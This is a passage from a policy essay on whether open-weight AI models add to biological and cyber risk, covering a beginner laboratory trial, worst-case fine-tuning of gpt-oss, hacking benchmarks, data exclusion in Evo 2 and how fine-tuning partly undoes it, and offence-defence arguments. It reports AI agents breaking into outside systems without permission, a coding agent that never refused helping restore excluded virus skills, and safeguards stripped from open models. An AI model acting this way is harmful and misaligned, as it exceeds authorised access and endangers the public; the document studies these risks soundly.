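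Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so AI may not have helped, though they estimated about an 86% chance that it did. They added this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

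The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A government would care a lot if nearly twice as many beginners could do such work, so the similar completion rates are weak reassurance. The upper limit of 2.6 is more informative, because it suggests that these models did not transform what beginners could do at a typical task.

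The models had outscored experts on some written biology tests, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both the AI users and the internet users rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying someone handling cells is easier than following written advice. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that it would have helped.

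Newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that make fewer mistakes of this kind, and people are becoming more skilled at using AI. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next, so the trial doesn't show that anyone could do the whole job alone, with or without AI.

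The researchers tested only closed models, but with the safety filters switched off, so the results should be a fair guide to how much an open model of similar ability would help a beginner. If open models follow closed ones by about four months, as Epoch estimates, people have been able to download models of roughly this ability since late 2025 or early 2026. In that case, the 1.4-fold estimate roughly measures how much those models help a beginner beyond what the internet already provides. Anyone releasing a better open model today would need to compare it with the open models that people already have.

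The trial included Claude Opus 4, the model in Anthropic's warning about weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open release applies only to models that could help beginners make such weapons, and the trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 could. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, has estimated a much larger effect than the trial found. The trial doesn't contradict his estimate, because he also considered help with planning, and small gains at several stages can multiply.

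### OpenAI's test of its own open model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible at biology and hacking before the company released it in August 2025. They wanted to find out how dangerous the model could become in the hands of an attacker who had technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case tests of this kind.

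Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with three leading open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk, at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. It was no better than o3 at hacking, and every model failed completely in simulated computer networks without hints.

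The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already available in open models but didn't significantly advance it. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. The researchers had not tried to improve the other models as they had gpt-oss, so their comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But they had limited training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

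OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also set the risk threshold, chose the rival models and designed many of the tests. Its summary says gpt-oss "underperforms" o3, which fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's, where the two models scored about the same. Outsiders had some part in the study, since SecureBio helped run its tests and METR gave feedback. Anyone with enough money can also repeat the work on the published weights, which is impossible with a closed model. However, such a check comes too late to stop the release if OpenAI was wrong.

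Even an accurate result would be weak evidence about later models, and Wallace and colleagues warned that small risks can add up over a series of releases.

### Four to seven months behind in hacking

Hacking is easier to study than biology because a model can attempt the whole job inside a simulated network. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks and a set of simulated networks to attack. The table shows the results for one network, where a 32-step attack on a company would take a human expert about 20 hours.

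| Open model | Separate tasks | Attack on the simulated company | Cost of one long attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated company than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, unlike most large companies. But V4-Pro's lower cost may partly make up for its lower ability. An attempt with either Opus model cost about $85, enough for 71 attempts with V4-Pro.

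AISI warned that its estimate does not apply to other abilities. Improving a model's programming will probably make it better at hacking too, but there is no reason to expect the same improvement in biology. AISI also would not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April 2026. If the lag stayed the same, an open model would reach their level between August and November.

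According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open model released in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Yet K3 had almost equalled OpenAI's best model on a general test of command-line work. An open model can therefore be nearly as useful to a business as the best closed models while being much less useful to an attacker, at least for a time. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

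### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The most promising remedy is data exclusion, which means leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn the related skill.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch with the same design and the same amount of training. For some of the models, they removed documents about biology that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless. Even a more careful filter, which used a small AI model to check some of the suspicious documents, needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

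The filtered models did much worse on the excluded subject and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to train them on the missing material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be finding good training material. The harmless substitute they used for such material came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. If they are right, data exclusion would work best alongside restrictions on the most dangerous data, such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels.

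Data exclusion doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies, and many current models can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but the laboratory trial suggests that such tests are a poor guide to practical help, so a model with a low score may still be useful to an attacker.

It is also unclear how well the method works on the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an encouraging result from Rathi and Radford (2026), who found that excluding data on a subject reduced performance more in larger models. However, their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more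 from the few documents that a filter misses.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several kinds of biology data, but the model still did as well on biology tests as a similar closed model trained on the full amount. This may not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because a model can learn a subject from half the usual material if the important facts appear many times. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to work out why one succeeded and another failed.

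Data exclusion seems to work best for specialised scientific knowledge. It does not reliably stop a model from producing offensive text, which takes no special knowledge. It is also unclear whether a developer could exclude hacking without making the model worse at programming and at finding flaws that need repair. Data exclusion is therefore least proven for hacking, the field where open models have most clearly become more dangerous.

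Excluding virology would also make a model less useful to people developing vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the owner of a closed model could let it look up the missing facts in a restricted database, but only for trusted users. The developer of an open model could not enforce such a limit, though an approved laboratory could still connect its own copy to a restricted database.

Developers can also delay releasing the weights until others have tested the model. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. The delay gives the company time to reconsider, but this helps only if it is willing to cancel a release that customers expect.

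### Do the sceptics' premises still hold?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) reviewed research on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. The review judged that much of this research was speculative or used immature methods, and that the available studies did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had made a similar criticism of research on open models in general. Many studies showed that a model could assist with something harmful but did not compare it to a search engine or other existing tools, so they could not measure how much risk the model added. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that open models had made the problem of fake sexual images worse, and they did not claim that the added risk was always small.

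The sceptics were right to criticise the quality of the evidence, and some researchers have since adopted their standard of comparing AI models with the alternatives. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, and Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival open models. But Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison. Even the only large laboratory trial was too small to settle the question.

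Sceptics also argue that facts about dangerous biology are already public and that laboratory skills are harder to acquire. The trial supports this view for the models of mid-2025, since people with only the internet were about as likely to finish as people with AI. The argument would fail if newer models became much better at teaching practical skills, or if robots did more of the laboratory work. It has never applied well to hacking, because a model can do much of the work itself.

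Another premise is that people who want to misuse a model can already get one just as good. This is true of most releases, because most open models are no better than the leading open model of the day, but it is not true of a model that sets a new record, as K3 did in hacking. Comparing such a model with closed ones is misleading if the closed services monitor their customers and can cut them off. A closed model counts as something attackers already have if they can misuse it without being stopped, which is why, for most of their biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

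Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the direct risk, because the largest open models are hard to run. But that difficulty protects the public less than it seems to, because one skilled group can alter a model and publish the result. Other people can then use the altered model without knowing how to make the changes themselves, though they still have to run it.

The two sides disagree about what to do when the evidence is weak. Sceptics want proof of added danger before a government restricts a useful tool. Opponents of open release want proof of safety first, because nobody can undo a release. The trial provides neither proof, since its interval includes both no effect and a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

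### Looking for cases of harm

The clearest documented harm from open-weight models comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The owner of a closed service could refuse such requests and close the user's account, so open weights probably make this crime much easier. The case shows that people will alter open models to cause harm when it takes little skill, but it doesn't show how much language models help people start epidemics or hack computers.

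Casper and colleagues found thousands of open language models that people had altered to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also identified some that people trained specifically for malicious tasks. These models are evidence of demand, but not of how many victims there have been. Some users may only want a model that will write violent fiction or help them test the security of their own computers.

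Connecting an ordinary crime to a particular open model is hard. A fraudulent email usually contains no sign of which model wrote it, and the developer of an open model cannot see who is using it. The owner of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. Public accounts of AI misuse are therefore likely to feature closed models more often, even if criminals prefer open ones. A small number of reported cases involving open language models would be weak evidence that they do little harm.

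People would notice an epidemic, but they might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. The absence of one so far also reveals little about a rare danger. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic were 1% a year, roughly what Righetti's estimate implies. The chance of seeing none in three years would be

0.99³ ≈ 97%.

It would take about 69 years to have an even chance of seeing one.

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide evidence sooner. If a kind of attack became more frequent soon after open models could first carry it out, but not when only closed models could, that would suggest open weights were responsible. Investigators would still have to rule out other causes, such as a newly discovered flaw in widely used software.

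## How much open genomic models and pathogen data add to the risk

Specialised biological models could extend what experts can do, whereas chatbots might help beginners do what experts already can. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological models may therefore pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need different policies.

Biological models are also harder to control. Many come from universities, and most already have open weights, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report*. They are small, too. One version of Evo 2, a leading genomic model, has 7 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black point out in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three graduate students built Boltz-1,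 the open rebuild of AlphaFold 3, in four months. Export controls on advanced chips would barely slow a team like that.

### What Evo 2 learned and what its makers left out

BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* describes a model whose weights, code and training resources are all public. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and its partners trained the model on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word, without labels marking the genes. Evolution removes many sequences that don't work, so a model that predicts the surviving ones well has to learn some of what makes DNA work.

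Researchers can use Evo 2 to judge a mutation by comparing the probability the model assigns to the sequence with and without it. A mutation that makes the sequence much less probable may well be harmful. This could help doctors interpret rare variants like those Myriad's competitors struggled with. Evo 2 can also write new DNA. The Microbiologist reports that it has produced sequences resembling bacterial genomes and large parts of yeast chromosomes. Researchers also used it to design DNA with chosen patterns of accessibility, which affect whether a cell can switch genes on. The patterns appeared as planned in mouse and human cells.

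Evo 2's makers excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", as quoted by Righetti and colleagues. Excluding only human viruses would probably have been less effective, because a model can learn about them from related viruses that infect other animals.

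The exclusion worked as intended in the published model. According to ScienceBlog, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. Its makers also tried to get it to produce proteins from harmful viruses and described the results as "effectively random".

### How well the exclusion survives further training

Outside researchers found that fine-tuning Evo 2 partly restored the missing skills (Black et al., 2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). After training on the excluded kind of virus, the model was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also did better than a version trained on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement did not come just from extra training.

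The recovered skill was weak. In one test of picking out mutations with a medically important effect, the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one mutation with the effect and one without, it would rank the one with the effect higher about six times in ten.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) compared Evo 2's predictions with laboratory measurements of what mutations do. Further training raised the average correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That brought Evo 2 close to a model whose makers had not excluded these viruses. The researchers also found signs that Evo 2 had learned some relevant information from the remaining data before the further training. They cautioned that its abilities were still limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

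A harmless example shows how little a correlation of 0.16 offers. Suppose a chemist wants the best of 100 versions of an enzyme for washing powder. The best one will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A chemist who trusts a predictor this weak can expect a gain of only about

0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4 standard deviations,

or roughly a sixth of what is available. The chemist would still have to test many versions in the laboratory.

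Neither study could show how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had kept viruses in the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by researchers at AISI, SecureBio and elsewhere, tested this in another family of models, with up to 3 billion parameters, by training them with and without viral proteins. Excluding viral proteins made the models worse at those proteins but hardly affected their performance on others. The effect was greater in larger models, and as model size increased, the models trained without viral data improved only about 36% as much at predicting viral mutations as those trained with it (uncertainty range 13% to 60%).

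Most of that loss came from one family of viruses, on which the unfiltered models had performed best. It was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that exclusion had made the largest model worse at predicting mutations. For many other viruses, exclusion may have made little difference because the models performed poorly to begin with. Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing power for this, but the amount stayed modest.

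O'Brien and colleagues had more encouraging results with language models, partly because good training text on dangerous biology is hard to find. The data withheld from genomic models are sequences, many of which scientists have already published. Excluding data therefore protects much better against people who would use a model unchanged than against those with the skill and data to modify it.

### The distance from a good score to a working virus

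All these tests measure predictions on a computer. A viral sequence that a model rates as highly probable is typical of viruses, but it may still not work. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 genomic models and found that the statistical quality of generated sequences was a poor guide to whether they were biologically plausible. The models also did worse on unfamiliar groups of viruses and on more recently discovered ones, where someone designing a new virus would need them most.

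Ye and colleagues see this mismatch as a possible security risk. It worries me less in today's models, because many sequences that a model rates as plausible would fail in a laboratory. But the mismatch also makes safety tests less reliable, because a model that predicts viral sequences badly may still be useful for some harmful tasks.

AI has already helped to produce a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria. The commentary on the *International AI Safety Report* describes how researchers used biological models to generate the virus's genome. Bacteria grow quickly and cheaply, so researchers can test many designs and discard the failures. Nobody can fully test in a dish whether a virus would spread between people, because that depends on its effects on human cells, the immune system and human behaviour. No public model appears to have designed a working new virus that infects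 people.

### The 13 tools behind a worrying percentage

The best-known survey of the danger is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers looked for tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They gave each of the 57 a score based on what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

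Thirteen of the 57 tools received the highest rating, "Red", which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as high concern. Another 15 were "Amber" and needed case-by-case assessment, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* says that eight of the 13 Red tools were open source. That gives the widely repeated figure:

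8 ÷ 13 ≈ 61.5%.

The decimal place makes this share look more precise than it is. If the researchers had classed one of those eight tools differently, it would have been 54%. If easy availability raised a tool's score, the scoring would partly explain why so many Red tools were open. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the Index does not name the tools it studied. The secrecy is justified, since a public list would also help anyone looking for the most dangerous tools.

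The commentary also cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the finding that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The report took that figure from someone else's survey, probably Epoch AI's, since Righetti and colleagues cite Epoch for a similar finding about safety tests. The table lists these figures with the counts behind them.

| Claim | Count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
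| 23% of leading tools cause high concern | 13 of 57 | How dangerous the other 1,074 tools are |
| 61.5% of those are fully open | 8 of 13 | Whether open tools are more dangerous or just easier to get |
| 3% of tools have any safeguard | About 11 of 375 | How many of the 375 need one |
| Fewer than 2.5% of releases had biosecurity tests first | Not given | How many of the releases needed testing |

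The 3% figure could be less alarming than it sounds, because a model that predicts how plants respond to drought may need no safeguard against making viruses. It would be more useful to know how many of the Red tools had safeguards. None of these figures measures uplift.

RAND is building an observatory that will rate new tools as they appear. It will publish summaries but share detailed assessments only with trusted government users, a form of managed access. Developers will also get a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools.

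### Why data may matter more than models

Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 today. The Protein Data Bank, which it was trained on, cost roughly $12 billion. If dangerous abilities also depend on such expensive data, controlling the data could reduce the risk more than controlling the models, which is an assumption behind the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels.

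In work by Ye and colleagues, variety in the training data mattered more than the size of the model. They retrained a small model on DNA from a wider range of organisms, and it did 67.5% better than the original.

It is less clear which data matters. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that organisms share ancestors, so a model may learn about one from data on another. If most of the dangerous ability can come from data on distant relatives, restricting virus data will do little. Existing tests give mixed results. Evo 2 seemed to learn something relevant from the data that remained after some virus data was excluded, but excluding viral proteins made the largest protein models much worse at one family of viruses.

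Drug companies and research funders are paying for large new data collections, which could bring great medical benefits but could also include results that are dangerous to publish. In an interview for Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Steph Guerra said she worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities, because companies already restrict access to much of what they produce. She also said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

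### Laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI agents

Someone with a dangerous design would still need DNA, laboratory equipment and the skill to turn a sequence into something that works. Most beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial could not complete even the core tasks, with or without a chatbot. A trained scientist would find the laboratory work much easier, but would usually still need to get the DNA from a supplier.

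Many suppliers of synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening has been voluntary in the United States, but two senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to make it compulsory. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that the bill relies on finding orders that resemble known threats, while AI might design a sequence that works in the same way but looks different. Newer screening software can catch some of these redesigned sequences. Suppliers can also update their safeguards after discovering a problem, unlike the developers of open models.

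AI agents, which can write code and operate other software over many steps, may reduce the skill needed for the computer work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, identifies two possible dangers. Agents could choose and run biological tools for people who don't know how, and they could help experts combine tools to design more harmful things than they could before. Agents might also help people rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. The brief relies on experts' views and other people's studies, so it doesn't measure these dangers.

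In studies so far, AI agents have been useful but unreliable. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents, found that they could choose tools and begin to operate them, and recommended separate tests of whether agents can produce good designs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that agents used protein design tools effectively but struggled to apply their knowledge consistently over several steps. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists. The agents did at least as well on well-documented procedures, had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity, and could not manage the whole process alone.

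Agents also make safeguards in open biological models easier to undo. In March 2026 one of Righetti's co-authors, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend using a commercial coding agent, which never refused, to restore some of the skill that Evo 2's safeguards had excluded. The improvement on viruses outside the new training data was small enough to be due to chance, and the engineer had far more relevant experience than most people. The experiment is weak evidence about what an ordinary person could do, but it shows that someone with no background in biology can now do work that used to require a computational biologist.

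A company that runs a closed agent could detect and stop such work, and Righetti and colleagues want developers to test for it. This would give the company some control over how people use open biological models, but only until an open-weight agent could do the same work. The Frontier Model Forum adds that protections inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The suppliers of DNA and laboratory services are therefore the checks that depend least on which models people can download.

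### Medical benefits and missing trials

Supporters of open biological models reply that the same abilities help people make medicines. A scientist who wants to predict how a virus will change, or which version of a viral protein would make a good vaccine, needs a model that works well on viruses. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, Anthony Costa of Nvidia said that Evo 2's broad release had given scientists around the world a new partner in tackling disease. Nvidia has a financial interest in such models because it sells the chips they run on, but a small laboratory can use and adapt Evo 2 without a company's permission.

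*Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity* argues that only a small community of researchers legitimately needs the most advanced protein models. If so, vetting them would be much easier than vetting every chatbot user. But they are spread over many countries, and a slow or politically biased gatekeeper could shut out the laboratories that gain most from free tools.

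Developers may eventually be able to avoid some of this tradeoff. Researchers are experimenting with training methods that confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model. A developer could remove that part before publishing the weights and let approved vaccine researchers use the complete version. It is too early to rely on this for large biological models.

For now, Evo 2 itself probably adds little to the risk. Righetti and colleagues say that other public models already outperform it on some tasks relevant to misuse, even after someone has restored part of Evo 2's missing skill. This also limits what Evo 2's makers achieved by excluding the data, since a person who wants those abilities can use another model.

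Nobody appears to have published a trial of how much biological models help people in the laboratory. Such a trial would need to include experts, since they are the people whose abilities these models might extend. Researchers could ask experienced biologists to improve a harmless enzyme, some with the latest models and some with only older methods. Suppose one in 1,000 designs made with older methods works, compared with one in 100 made with AI. A laboratory testing 50 designs a week would then need about two weeks to find a working one with AI, instead of 20. In a second trial, researchers could give AI agents to biologists who had never used design software and count how many did as well as the experts.

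## Whether openness helps defenders and overseers more than attackers

A design tool that shortens the search for a working protein from 20 weeks to two helps a vaccine developer as much as an attacker. The public could still end up less safe, because the developer must then test the vaccine in trials, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people, while the attacker can skip those steps.

### What decides the balance

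The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) highlights two of them: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. The balance also depends on how many more people will work on defences once they can see the problem.

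Software often does well on these tests. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers because software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of one can change the code. Microsoft's open letter relies on this experience when it says that openness can make AI more secure. But openness only gives people the chance to look for flaws. A serious one called Heartbleed was in the public code of OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

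The lesson from open-source software may not carry over to AI models. An open-source program is itself what needs protecting, so repairing it removes the danger. Someone who misuses an open-weight model attacks something else, such as a hospital's computers or the human body, and studying the model doesn't fix weaknesses in those targets. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that publication does less good when a weakness is hard to fix. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that open release would increasingly favour attackers as models became more capable. No one could yet test this on models that can hack, so their conclusion rests more on reasoning than evidence.

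### Patches that arrive late

A programmer can often fix a software flaw within days and make the fix available to millions of computers at once, but somebody has to install it. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used the same flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. Attackers can now move much faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that, in one case, AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

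AI speeds up defenders too. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, or to more than eleven times as many. A discovery protects nobody until someone acts on it, however. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes this race mathematically. In one version of its model, defenders keep the expected number of attacks finite only if

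g < d and g < p,

where g is the growth rate of attacker activity, d is the rate at which defenders discover flaws and p is the rate at which they patch them. Defenders with a fixed budget do best by balancing discovery and patching. Suppose, with invented figures, that they can afford rates adding up to 10. With 5 for each, they can withstand any growth below 5. With 8 for discovery and 2 for patching, they can withstand only growth below 2.

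In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Patching becomes fast enough, but discovery is still too slow, and the expected number of attacks becomes infinite. The result is theoretical, but it shows how giving both sides the same AI could make a manageable problem unmanageable.

Zhang argues that open weights favour attackers because an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against every possible one. That is true of getting in, but a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing each step of the 32-step attack that AISI simulated. The chance that an attacker finishes unnoticed is

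0.95^32 ≈ 19%.

This helps only organisations that are watching. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points to poorly funded organisations with old computer systems, which face attackers who use AI but can't adopt AI defences themselves. A small clinic may be free to download the same model as its attacker but have nobody who can run it. Open release may therefore help large companies defend themselves while leaving such clinics worse off.

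### What the COVID-19 genome made possible

The release of the COVID-19 virus's genome is probably the best example of open biological data helping defenders. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January 2020, and on 11 January his colleague Edward Holmes posted the sequence on a public website. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. They moved so quickly partly because earlier research on related viruses had shown which protein to target. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

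Attackers gained little from the genome because the virus was already spreading. But publishing the design of a dangerous virus that doesn't yet exist would give them something they could not get elsewhere.

American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after Holmes posted the genome. Designing it took two of those days, so an AI model that produced the design instantly would have made the vaccine available two days sooner. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, and delivery took longer still. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

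Amodei expects a strong asymmetry for this reason. In Anthropic's July post, he worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, but that American programme had an authorised vaccine in less than a year, so his timescale fits only if it includes vaccinating most people. An epidemic keeps spreading until then. If cases double every week, they increase more than a thousandfold in ten weeks.

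*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. This weakens Kokotajlo's hope that the owners of superior closed systems could protect everyone from people with open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

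Governments can supplement vaccines by improving air filtration and stockpiling protective equipment before anyone knows which virus is coming. These measures don't depend on quick access to data or on the best AI model, so they would help whether or not developers publish their models' weights.

### Defensive work that used open weights

In July 2026 Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate an attack on its own systems. An AI agent had broken in and left a record of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse the record with closed models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. They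 finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any attack data or credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it also said the episode was no argument against safeguards on closed ones. Managed access could have solved the problem if a provider had approved the company beforehand, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme afterwards. But a victim can't count on already being approved when an attack starts. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that access to leading models can also be revoked, as happened to foreign users of Fable in June.

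Some safety research also depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Because outside researchers could download Evo 2, they were able to test its safeguards and found that further training could partly undo them. The owner of a closed model could have run the same test but might never have published the result. However, anyone else who downloads Evo 2 can exploit the same weakness.

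*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) used Evo 2 to look for genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Metagenomic data contain DNA from many organisms mixed together, here microbes from chicken guts and human skin. Without retraining Evo 2, the researchers recorded its internal signals as it processed each sequence, then trained a very small program to recognise resistance genes from those signals. Given one sequence with a resistance gene and one without, the best version would rank the one with the gene higher about 98% of the time. A simpler version scored 89%, and did about as well on short, error-prone sequences that imitated a sequencing machine's output.

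The program's warnings are less reliable in practice than those figures suggest, because half the test sequences contained resistance genes, whereas most genes in a real sample do not confer resistance. Suppose one gene in 100 confers resistance, and a program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 genes it would flag 90 correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about one warning in 12 would be real. Guntoro and colleagues, who did the work for a hackathon, therefore propose it as a cheap first check. Outsiders could not have built this program on a closed model without the owner's help, because closed services normally return only a model's outputs.

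Defenders can sometimes share a discovery without publishing everything. For example, researchers found a gap in how DNA orders are screened and helped suppliers fix it while restricting access to the details.

### Closed models that reached outside systems

In 2026 four owners of closed models acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests, although owners of closed models say they can control what their models do.

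| Company | When it happened | When the public learned | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July, with warning signs from May | 16 to 21 July | Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Unclear | August | Meta made a statement |
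| Google | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal reported it |

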